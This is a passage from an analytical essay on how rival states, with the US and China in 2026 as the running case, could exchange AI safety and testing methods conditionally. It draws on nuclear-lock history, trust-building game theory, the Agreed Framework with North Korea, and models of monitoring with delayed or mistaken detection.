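A can replicate the method on its own systems. Suppose B sends its technique for spotting faked sensor data. A makes 100 fakes and finds that its current tool catches 70 and B's catches 90. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Repeating the trial with this year's fakes would show whether the technique is out of date.

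Replication reveals much less about what B has left out. For example, B may know of a kind of fake that its detector always misses. In Stein's model a bogus idea is useless, so a player who wants to cheat does better by staying quiet. But a detector with a hidden blind spot could be worth more to B than silence, because A might rely on it in a crisis. A should keep its old detector running beside the new one and treat any software B has compiled as hostile until A's own engineers have rebuilt it from the source code.

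The two states could jointly choose a problem that matters to both and reveals nothing about either's weapons, such as telling airliners from military aircraft in poor visibility, using commercial radar images. Each would send its method to a neutral institute, which would score it on images that neither state had seen. Both states would see the scores, and a trivial or false method would score badly. Working on the same problem also makes it more likely that one state's next step will build on the other's last one, which is a condition for the honest conversations Stein describes.

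American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured the same underground nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site, to compare their methods of estimating a test's force. This approach has a weakness for targeting software, because a method that does well on commercial images can fail on military sensors. The US Air Force's missile-finding program failed after such a change of sensor.

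If A sends first, B can read A's method and then send something poorer. The states can prevent this by exchanging cryptographic fingerprints of their files in advance. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Each state sends its fingerprint on Monday and its file on Friday. Each can then check that the other sent the file it had prepared.

The fingerprint shows that nobody swapped the file, but it doesn't show whether the file is useful. Simultaneous release also cannot work for methods that build on each other, because B needs to see A's method before improving on it. Simultaneous release suits an opening exchange of methods the states already have, and taking turns is better suited to any joint work that follows.

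### Locks that the United States described to its rival

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines why the United States shared some nuclear safety and security technologies with other nuclear states and withheld others. Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that a leading state's interest in safer foreign arsenals does not fully explain these decisions, because some technologies are harder to transfer than others. A description is enough to transfer a simple method, but a complex one depends on practical knowledge that engineers find hard to write down. They have to work closely with their foreign counterparts, with enough trust to discuss a safety feature without revealing the design of the weapon around it.

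A state can tell a rival about a safety device without handing over the design, as the United States did with permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. A congressional delegation that visited NATO bases in 1960 found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very little protection against unauthorised use. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at a public conference in Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. To design their own locks, Soviet engineers needed only the idea of a warhead that does not arm without a code held elsewhere.

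The American disclosure was unconditional. Once McNaughton had described the locks in a public speech, Washington could not take the information back if Moscow behaved badly. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would lock its own weapons, but they had no penalty ready if it didn't. In the running example's terms, e was far larger than k, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer could have destroyed American cities, while the idea of a lock did little for Soviet war planning. The case is good evidence that a state will help a bitter rival when it gives up little by helping and the shared danger is great, but it is no evidence that an exchange of disclosures can sustain itself.

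Chinese scientists asked the United States for help with warhead locks three decades later, in the 1990s. By then, engineers had built newer locks deep into the warhead so that a thief could not easily bypass them, and explaining how such a lock resisted a thief meant explaining part of the warhead's design. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke down at the end of the decade, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen warhead designs.

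American help to Pakistan mostly did not involve the warheads themselves. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, detectors and training to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons and material, but it did not share its warhead locks. Some Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might hide a switch that could disable their warheads. Safety technology from a distrusted supplier raises the same doubt as B's detector, even if the supplier is honest.

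Cooperation between the United States and Russia on nuclear weapons in the 1990s comes closest to a trade of disclosures. Weapons scientists from the two countries began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and in 1994 their governments agreed to exchange unclassified information about the safety and security of warheads. Each side had decades of experience to offer, although the United States paid for much of the resulting work in Russia.

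The Soviet case gives Ding's argument its strongest support, because the United States shared the idea with an enemy at a very tense moment. The other cases are harder to interpret. Technical complexity and political relations varied together, since Washington was friendlier with Moscow than with Beijing for much of the 1990s, and fear of espionage alone could explain the refusal to China. The United States is also the supplier in every case, so the comparison doesn't show how a follower would decide what to disclose.

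If the pattern also holds for AI, A would face an awkward choice about what to offer. The principles of good testing would be easy to share and hard to withhold, so they would give A little leverage. A's test library and its engineers' help would be worth trading for, but sharing them would require regular contact between people whom each government suspects of spying.

American experts found a partial way around this with France in the 1970s. French scientists described their own nuclear work, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a practice known as negative guidance. A could respond to B's description of its tests in the same way, without handing over the library. But France was an ally, whereas B would have to expose its weak points to a military rival before receiving anything.

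The United States and China still have some technical contact in the nuclear field. In *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress describe cooperation that continued despite disputes over trade and the South China Sea. NTI reports that experts from both countries met for two days in July 2026 at the nuclear security centre near Beijing, as part of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2018. If Ding is right about trust, AI specialists would need years of such meetings before their governments could exchange anything complicated.

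### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, chaired by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said on 24 September that it took place under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again in the last quarter of the year.

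The summit that followed in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although US officials had announced plans for the incident line beforehand. The White House account included the line and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". In the same prepared remarks, on 10 November, he spoke of a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase described the relationship as a whole, and he did not say that either side would stop sharing if the other sent nothing useful.

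After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said that both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent reported is much broader, but only the US government has described it.

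The table sets out how the three elements look against the requirements of a conditional exchange.

| Element | What passes between the states | Condition in the published accounts | What the other side can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | None | Whether a warning arrived, but not which incidents the sender kept quiet |
| Testing practices | Descriptions of how to evaluate models before release | None | The descriptions, but not whether laboratories follow them |
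| Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing | None | Very little, because the decisions happen inside armed forces |

The incident channel is the most concrete of the three, but how it would work is still unclear. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, neither side can accuse the other of failing to report. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, but a detonation is a much clearer event than a "serious incident" with a model.

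The channel can be useful even when disclosure is unconditional. If one of B's systems goes wrong near A's forces, B has its own reason to explain that it did not intend an attack. That motive is strongest for incidents A would notice anyway and weakest for failures inside a Chinese or American laboratory, which would embarrass the sender and might teach its rival something about an unreleased model. To get both kinds of report, a designer could ask for a fixed number of anonymised laboratory failures each year, so that it would be obvious if a state sent none.

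Exchanging testing practices resembles McNaughton's speech more than a disclosure bargain. If the practices are general guidance, each side probably gains by giving them away, so neither could credibly threaten to withhold them. The arrangement would be closer to Stein's kind of exchange if one side ran the other's test on its own model and returned results that the other needed for the next version of the test. The side that wrote the test could then judge the exchange by whether its tests had improved.

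The human-involvement understanding is a form of restraint, and no published account links it to a transfer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They have yet to decide which operations count as major. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a minute would be "involved" under one reading but not under another.

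#### Chip controls alongside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI computing. TechRadar reports that the new rules cover access to advanced processors through overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations could rent computing power without buying restricted hardware. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead and said cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from pursuing an advantage.

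On 1 December, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of issuing rules on remote access to computing power and on advanced semiconductors to suppress China's AI development (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*).

No published account links the controls to China's conduct in the AI dialogue, so China gains no relief by disclosing a good testing method and risks no new restriction by disclosing a poor one. The United States could offer access to chips in exchange for restraint, but chips, unlike a test library, would speed up its rival. The offer might also be worth less than it seems. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can get under licence, while China builds up its own supply.

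The controls could also weaken the exchange of disclosures over time. If they hold back China's most advanced models, Chinese laboratories will have fewer frontier-model failures to report, and the United States will gain less from their replies, which lowers r in Stein's terms. A government that already sees the controls as an effort to suppress its industry may also suspect that American testing advice is meant to slow it down. It could check the advice by running the tests itself, which is a good reason to start with methods that either side can easily replicate.

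Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, disputes unrelated to AI safety could disrupt it. The trade truce reached in Busan in October 2025 is due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Washington accuses Beijing of breaking its promise on rare earth supplies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop too, China would lose the American disclosures even if its own had been honest. But the arrangement also gives Bessent and He Lifeng the authority to trade across subjects, so they could make up for a shortfall in disclosures with a concession on another subject. UDN reported that both governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. An agreed list of what each side will send, with dates, would do more to make the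 exchange conditional than another statement of shared principles.

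## Ordering the first steps so that trust can grow

A dated list must also specify what each side sends first, and that choice depends on what each believes about the other. Suppose B is one of two types. A reciprocator cooperates as long as A does. An opportunist cooperates only while it waits for a better chance to cheat. Asking B which type it is would not help A, since an opportunist would also claim to be a reciprocator. Let p be A's trust, the probability it assigns to B being a reciprocator.

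### How much trust a first step needs

Suppose A shares a full package of safety methods, gaining 10 if B reciprocates and losing 10 if B exploits it. If B reciprocates with probability p, A gets 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, so the offer is worth making only if p is at least 1/2.

Now suppose A begins with a step a tenth as large and offers the full package a year later only if B has reciprocated. If B is a reciprocator, A gains 1 now and 10 next year, which is worth 9 today at a δ of 0.9, for a total of 10. If B is an opportunist that cheats at once, A loses 1 and stops. Starting is worthwhile for A if 10p ≥ 1 − p, so its trust p must be at least 1/11, or about 0.09, which is equivalent to odds of ten to one against B being a reciprocator.

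This depends on the opportunist cheating at once, but it may prefer to wait. Suppose its gain from cheating equals A's loss. It gets 1 by cheating on the first step. If it behaves for a year and then cheats on the full package, it gets 10, which is worth 9 today. It will therefore behave, and A will learn nothing from the first year. A will again need a trust of 1/2 to send the package.

An opportunist that earns nothing while it waits will cheat now only if next year's step, once discounted, is no larger than this year's. If steps grow by more than 1/δ − 1 a year, which is 11 percent at a δ of 0.9, it gains more by cheating later. In practice, B also benefits before it cheats, for example by using the methods A has already sent. If a year of good behaviour earns B a fraction w of what cheating that year would bring, each step can be at most (1 − w)/δ times the last without giving B a reason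 to wait. At a δ of 0.9 and a w of 0.1, that ratio is 1, so the steps cannot grow at all.

| Opportunist's δ | Fastest growth if waiting earns nothing | Yearly increases needed to go from 1 to 10 | Fastest growth if waiting earns a tenth | Yearly increases needed to go from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11% | 22 | None | Never gets there |
| 0.76 | 32% | 9 | 18% | 14 |
| 0.62 | 61% | 5 | 45% | 7 |

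These values of δ match races with a 5, 20 and 35 percent chance of ending after each year. An opportunist that expects the race to end soon has less to gain from waiting, so A can raise the stakes faster. But the race may well end before the steps reach full size. Even when waiting earns nothing, the chance that the race lasts long enough is about one in three in the first row and below one in seven in the other two.

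State A can reach full sharing sooner by setting conditions that hurt a state planning to attack but place little burden on a peaceful one. If an opportunist loses half of what cheating would bring for each year it stays in the arrangement, the steps can grow by two thirds a year at a δ of 0.9, and five increases are enough.

### A concession that an opportunist would not make

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A signal of good intentions is credible when it requires a sacrifice that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to make. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made such a concession in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern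 Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions.

Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, develops the theory further. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe its two-round model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In the model, two states do not know each other's type. Each is either benign, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate.

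| Outcome for a player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The second round uses these payoffs, and the first uses the same payoffs multiplied by a number α. If α is 0.2, the stakes in the first round are a fifth of those in the second. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign.

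A hostile player could pretend to be benign in the first round. If the other player is benign, pretending loses α now, because a hostile player gets α from mutual cooperation and 2α from cheating. The hostile player then gains 2 by cheating in the second round. If the other player is also hostile, pretending loses α and gains nothing later. The average benefit of pretending is t(2 − α) − (1 − t)α = 2t − α, so a hostile player cheats at once if α is at least 2t.

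A benign player that cooperates gains α + 2 over the two rounds if the other player is benign and loses α otherwise. If t is below one half, it cooperates as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

The first round separates the types when the stakes fall between those two limits. At a trust of one third, α can range from about 0.67 to 2. At a trust of one tenth, it has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Some range always works, so Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are initially. But the range gets very narrow when trust is low, and a government would have to choose stakes within it without knowing the other side's payoffs. If the first round is too small, hostile players join in and it reveals little, and if it is too large, benign players stay out.

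### Small steps that grow slowly

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other wants lasting cooperation, and the two jointly set the stakes. The stakes start low and rise as the partners learn about each other. In an outline of the project, Watson explained that a party with no interest in lasting cooperation "may be induced to cheat early on when the stakes are low". He gave the example of arms treaties, in which countries rarely make a huge cut at once because it would be disastrous for the one that complied if the other cheated. Instead, they agree on a few issues and add more later.

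Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) found that cooperation can begin from any level of trust above zero if the first stakes are low enough. Hua and Watson's *Starting small in project choice* (2022) reached the same conclusion, for any mixture of types, in a game where one side sets the size of a project each period and the other decides whether to betray the first.

Kydd and Watson seem to give opposite advice about the size of the first step, mostly because their models differ in what comes next. In Kydd's model everything is at stake in the second round, so an opportunist would take a small first step to reach the large reward that follows. The first step therefore has to exceed a minimum size to prove anything. In Watson's model the first step can be tiny, because each step is only a little larger than the last and an opportunist gains little by waiting. A tiny opening gesture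 followed by a large package proves nothing and gives an opportunist a large reward for a short wait.

When trust is one tenth, the second round in Kydd's model can be five times as large as the first, while the simple calculation allows growth of only 11 percent. The models differ because in Kydd's, a hostile state that pretends to be trustworthy is also unsure about the other side. It probably faces another hostile state, which would exploit its show of good faith, so pretending is risky. In the simple calculation B takes no such risk, because A always sends its step. Watson's abstract also reports that stakes rise and types separate faster when both sides are uncertain. A would therefore learn more from a first exchange in which both states release something on the same day than from sending its own file and waiting for a reply.

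A slow schedule is hard to keep because, after a few honest rounds, both governments are more confident and would like to skip ahead to the full package. An opportunist that expects this will wait until then to cheat. Watson therefore looked for schedules that the partners would not want to renegotiate, and found that a strong version of this condition leaves only one path of rising stakes.

### Whether people build trust this way

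Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations. Players learned their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to twice as much. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type for money, then played the second.

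As Kydd predicted, cooperating in the first round was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But they also cooperated less often as the stakes rose, and pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

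Cooperation was disappointingly low. Across all levels of trust, the best first stake led to cooperation in just over 40 percent of benign pairs. Even with high trust, the best figure was 54 percent, where the model predicts 100 percent. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at mid-range stakes. Many players were too pessimistic about their partners. Those who defected first when cooperating was the better choice guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, against 79 percent for those who cooperated. Governments have more time and better advice than students, but they also have officials whose job is to consider the worst case, which could make them too pessimistic as well.

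Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, divided a fixed sum between two stages of a prisoner's dilemma. Joint earnings were highest with roughly a third of the stakes in the first stage and two thirds in the second. In some sessions the computer set the division. In others each player proposed one and the computer picked one of the two proposals. Players learned to start small. In the 20-game sessions, an average of 36 percent did so in the first six games and 54 percent in the last six. In the last ten games, groups that chose their own division earned about 10 percent more than groups whose division was set for them. Part of the difference remained in comparisons of games with similar divisions, although it was not significant under the strictest of three tests.

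Their explanation is that proposing a moderate first step signals that a player understands the game and wants it to succeed. Players earned less after proposals near the extremes than when a computer set the same stakes. So A might learn something about B from the schedule B asks for, before either has sent a file. A demand for nearly everything in the first year, or nearly everything at the end, would be a bad sign.

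Starting small also wastes opportunities when trust is already fairly high. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared a repeated game that offered no, low or high trust with a version that offered only no or high trust. In their baseline game, a sender who does not trust the receiver gets 24. Low trust brings the sender 32 if the receiver honours it and 20 otherwise, while high trust brings 56 or 0. The gradual version raised joint earnings in only one of four pairs of treatments. In that pair, some receivers were computers programmed always to default, and the sender's return from trust was relatively low. In the other three, most senders were ready to trust fully when they had no smaller option, and offering small steps made no difference or reduced joint earnings.

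Trust between two military rivals is probably low enough that starting with small steps is worth the delay. Gradual steps are less necessary for parts of the exchange where the danger is modest. For example, two governments that would lose little if the other's incident reports were dishonest don't need to spend five years working up to full reports.

### Osgood's announced first moves

One government still has to move first, and each may wait for the other. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of conciliatory steps, explains that they are meant to reduce tension, and carries out each one on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to reciprocate in whatever form the rival chooses.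 If the rival does, the initiator takes larger steps. If the rival exploits the steps, the initiator responds firmly and in proportion, then returns to conciliation.

Osgood also required that no step reduce the initiator's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack or to meet a conventional one. The steps should vary in kind and place so that the rival cannot exploit a pattern, and the rival should be able to check that they happened. GRIT still has advocates, and Common Dreams (2022) published an argument for trying it in the war in Ukraine.

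GRIT resembles tit-for-tat with a more generous start. Two states playing tit-for-tat can go on withholding forever once both have begun. Osgood's initiator cooperates several times without a reply, which gives a doubtful rival more than one chance to join. Under Kydd's theory, though, a step that leaves the initiator's military strength untouched does little to show good intent, because an opportunist could take it too. The rival has to judge the initiator by the number of steps and by whether they match its announcements.

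#### Laboratory tests

Psychologists began to test the idea in the 1960s. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick (1968) used a disarmament game in which players could convert missiles into factories. Players cooperated more with scripted opponents that made conciliatory moves and announced them honestly than players in ordinary pairs did with each other.

Svenn Lindskold ran the longest series of experiments. His participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, usually against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had scripted. Under the GRIT script, the opponent stated that it wanted to reduce conflict, announced its cooperative moves, made them as announced, and retaliated when the participant exploited it. Lindskold and Collins (1978) found that this script produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat or a script of cooperating half the time, among both individuals and groups. Lindskold, Walters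 and Koutsourais (1983) reported that players classified beforehand as competitive responded just as well to GRIT as those classified as cooperative.

These experiments are good evidence that people reciprocate announced conciliation, but weaker evidence that rival states would. The scripted opponent always did what it announced. Participants could see every move at once and knew they could lose only a few points. Because the script combined announcements with generous moves and measured retaliation, the comparison with tit-for-tat also doesn't show which of these led participants to cooperate.

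#### The test-ban moves of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In October Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

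The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "The Kennedy Experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that mostly symbolic gestures, with each side answering the other's, lowered tension and made possible a treaty that years of negotiation had failed to produce. When Washington slowed its gestures in the autumn, the improvement in relations slowed too. He considered the episode a partial test of the theory because nobody had planned it as one and it ended early.

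Critics of this reading can point to several other explanations. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, so they lost little by pausing. Missiles were already making the bombers that Khrushchev gave up less important. Underground testing and the arms race both continued after the treaty. We cannot tell from a single case how much the gestures added.

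The moves required too little sacrifice to reveal much about either side's type. But they may have helped if the leaders were in something like a stag hunt, where each wanted a treaty but doubted that the other did. A public, dated announcement could then settle that doubt without proving anything about long-term intentions.

A similar move failed two decades later. Gorbachev announced a unilateral halt to all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended it several times. The Reagan administration, which wanted to keep testing, objected that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. An announced concession does little when the other side prefers to continue no matter what its rival does. Gorbachev had more success in 1991, when he and President George H. W. Bush exchanged reductions in short-range nuclear weapons without a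 treaty or inspections.

#### Steps a rival can see

The Soviet Union could check Kennedy's pledge because it could detect an atmospheric test from far away. Software offers no such signal. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out that in 1962 Moscow could see American forces go on alert, then see the alert level fall when the crisis eased. Most cyber capabilities need no visible mobilisation, so a rival can hardly tell when they stand down. If A announced that it had paused work on an autonomous targeting system, its rival would have the same difficulty confirming it.

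B can observe a safety transfer more easily than a pause, because B receives the transfer. A could start by announcing three deliveries over a year, beginning with a set of foggy commercial radar images that its own software had misread. It would send each on the stated date and invite any comparable reply, such as a failure report or a visit to a test range. If B offered nothing in return that year, A would have lost very little and would still have its main library to bargain with.

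### Handing methods over in instalments

Even after the first steps have gone well, A gives B more reason to hold back by sharing its methods gradually than by sending them all at once. Suppose A has ten finished methods, each worth 3 to B, and B gives up 1 for each year of restraint. If A sends all ten in the first year, B gains 30 but gets nothing for further restraint, so it has reason to rush. If A sends one method a year, after seeing that B has held back, B gives up 1 and gains 3 each time.

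Thomas Schelling described the same device in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who each promise a large donation if the other also gives may both hesitate to go first. If they split their donations into small contributions, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one contribution at a time.

After the tenth method A has nothing more to offer, and if both states know this from the start, the bargain unravels from the end, as it does in a race with a known last year. Uncertainty about each other's motives can delay this. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 1982 finding by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson that if players believe their opponent might be principled, even selfish players may cooperate for most of a long game to pass for principled ones. Cooperation is then most likely to break down in the last few rounds, so A should not leave its most valuable method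 until then.

A and B could also avoid having a last instalment by making each delivery smaller than the one before. Suppose they are trading disclosures and each has a stock of ten methods. With v at 3 and c at 1 for each method, the patience condition δv ≥ c holds if each delivery is at least 37 percent of the one before. If each delivery is half the previous one, the states send 5 methods, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on without end. Enough is always still to come to make the current delivery worthwhile.

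Real methods do not divide that finely, and an eighth of a testing tool may be useless. But new work can refill the stock, and A's test scenes need replacing each year anyway. The calculation still shows a conflict, because A should start small and increase deliveries to learn B's type, but start large and shrink them to keep a fixed stock from running out. A sensible plan would start with a few small tests, move to the main body of methods, and then continue with regular updates with no announced end.

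### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a long, staged bargain, in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea had announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, two larger ones under construction, and a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel. Under the agreement, it would freeze all these facilities and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, the United States would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

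| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Freeze the reactors and the separation plant, admit inspectors | Deliver the first oil, begin to lift trade restrictions |
| While the new reactors were being built | Keep the freeze, store the spent fuel safely | Deliver oil every year, build up diplomatic relations |
| Before delivery of the key nuclear parts | Account fully for its past plutonium production | Complete a significant part of the reactor project |
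| Completion | Finish dismantling the old facilities | Finish the second reactor |

The early stages suited two states that had little trust in each other. North Korea could restart its reactor if the oil stopped, and the United States kept its leverage because burned oil had to be replaced. Inspectors living near the site could see whether the freeze held, and it did for eight years. The two unfinished reactors never operated.

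Both sides fell behind on the rest. A consortium that included South Korea and Japan did not break ground for the new reactors until 1997 or pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002, a few months before the target date. Oil shipments often arrived late, partly because Congress was slow to pay for them. Washington did not ease its main trade sanctions until 2000. North Korea resisted the work that inspectors needed to reconstruct its past plutonium production. It also quarrelled over the use of a South Korean reactor design and fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. The launch did not violate the agreement, but Japan responded by temporarily withholding its contribution.

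In October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of their secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Americans reported that the North Koreans had admitted to the programme. North Korea later denied having done so and said it had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants.

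The consortium stopped shipping oil to North Korea in December 2002. Within weeks North Korea had removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

Later evidence supports the suspicion, though not every claim made in 2002. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2007 a US intelligence official told the Senate that analysts were confident about North Korea's earlier purchases but only moderately confident that the programme was continuing. In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker a hall that appeared to hold about 2,000 centrifuges.

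This record fits an opportunist that collected oil while preparing another route, but it also fits a wary reciprocator that hedged when the promised reactors and diplomatic relations did not come. Eight years of compliance with the freeze could not show which it was, because both types would have complied. The United States spent about $400 million on the consortium, mostly for oil, while the reactors had a budget of $4.6 billion. An opportunist therefore had good reason to comply during the small early stages, since it received oil each year and the much more valuable reactors were still to come.

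The agreement left a full account of North Korea's past plutonium production until near the end, although that step would have given the United States the most information. Requiring it earlier would have been a better test in Kydd's sense, since a state hiding bombs would have had much to lose by complying. But North Korea had refused to give such an account in the crisis before the agreement, and demanding one in the first year might have left the reactors running. The negotiators postponed the test and got an eight-year freeze on plutonium production.

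For A and B, a middle-sized test in the second or third year would be a reasonable compromise. A might offer its decoy scenes, which make up a good part of the library's value, if B let A's engineers watch a live trial in which human operators approve each strike. If B refused, A would have lost only the small deliveries it had already made. A's deliveries would need secure funding for the whole period, because B would judge A's type by whether they arrived on time.

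## Responding to a suspected violation when monitoring is imperfect

When the United States confronted North Korea over uranium enrichment in October 2002, purchases for the program had apparently begun years earlier, and Washington's only evidence was intelligence. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that A learns at the end of each round whether B kept its side of the bargain, and that A is never wrong. But A may learn late, which lets B profit in the meantime, or it may mistake honest conduct for cheating and punish a partner it wanted to keep.

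### How late a discovery can come

Suppose that A sends its test scenes in the same round in which B is supposed to hold back, and that A discovers rushing only after L rounds. A then stops sharing for good. B has collected v in each of those rounds without paying the cost of restraint, g, so rushing is worth v(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) to it. Restraint is worth (v − g)/(1 − δ). B therefore holds back only if

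δ^L ≥ g/v.

The right side is 1/3 in the running example. At a δ of 0.9, the bargain holds for delays of up to ten rounds, because 0.9^10 is 0.35. At a δ of 0.76, it holds for up to four rounds, because 0.76^4 is just above 1/3. If each round of rushing also adds 1 to B's expected gain from winning the race, the right side rises to 2/3, and the longest delay falls to three rounds at a δ of 0.9 and one round at 0.76.

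The ten-year limit accounts only for B's incentives. If detection took that long, A would spend ten years making transfers and getting no restraint in return. B might also win outright before A noticed anything. A's response window is the time between B starting to cheat and B's gain becoming decisive, and A must both detect the violation and act on it within that window. If B needs three years to field a weapon that settles the contest, discovering the violation in the fourth year is too late, however patient B is. A therefore has to compare its likely detection delay with the ten-year limit, and that delay plus its reaction time with the response window.

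### False alarms and how long to punish

The classic treatment of mistaken suspicion is an economics paper, Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). It models firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not what the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still break out, because whenever the price drops below a set level, every firm raises its output for a fixed number of periods before cutting back again.

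A and B can use the same rule for trading disclosures. Suppose that both see an alarm, which might be a leaked document or a suspicious test result. It sounds with probability 0.1 when both comply and 0.5 when one cheats, and both then stop sharing for T rounds. Let V be the value of the bargain to each state at the start of a sharing round. The state gets 2 now. With probability 0.9 the bargain continues next round, and with probability 0.1 it resumes only after T rounds without sharing. That gives

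V = 2/(1 − 0.9δ − 0.1δ^(T+1)).

A cheat gains 1 today and raises the chance of an alarm by 0.4. An alarm delays the bargain by T rounds, which costs the cheat δ(1 − δ^T)V. Both states comply if

1 ≤ 0.4δ(1 − δ^T)V.

| Rounds without sharing (T) | Value of the bargain (V) at δ = 0.9 | Expected penalty for cheating (must reach 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 0.66 |
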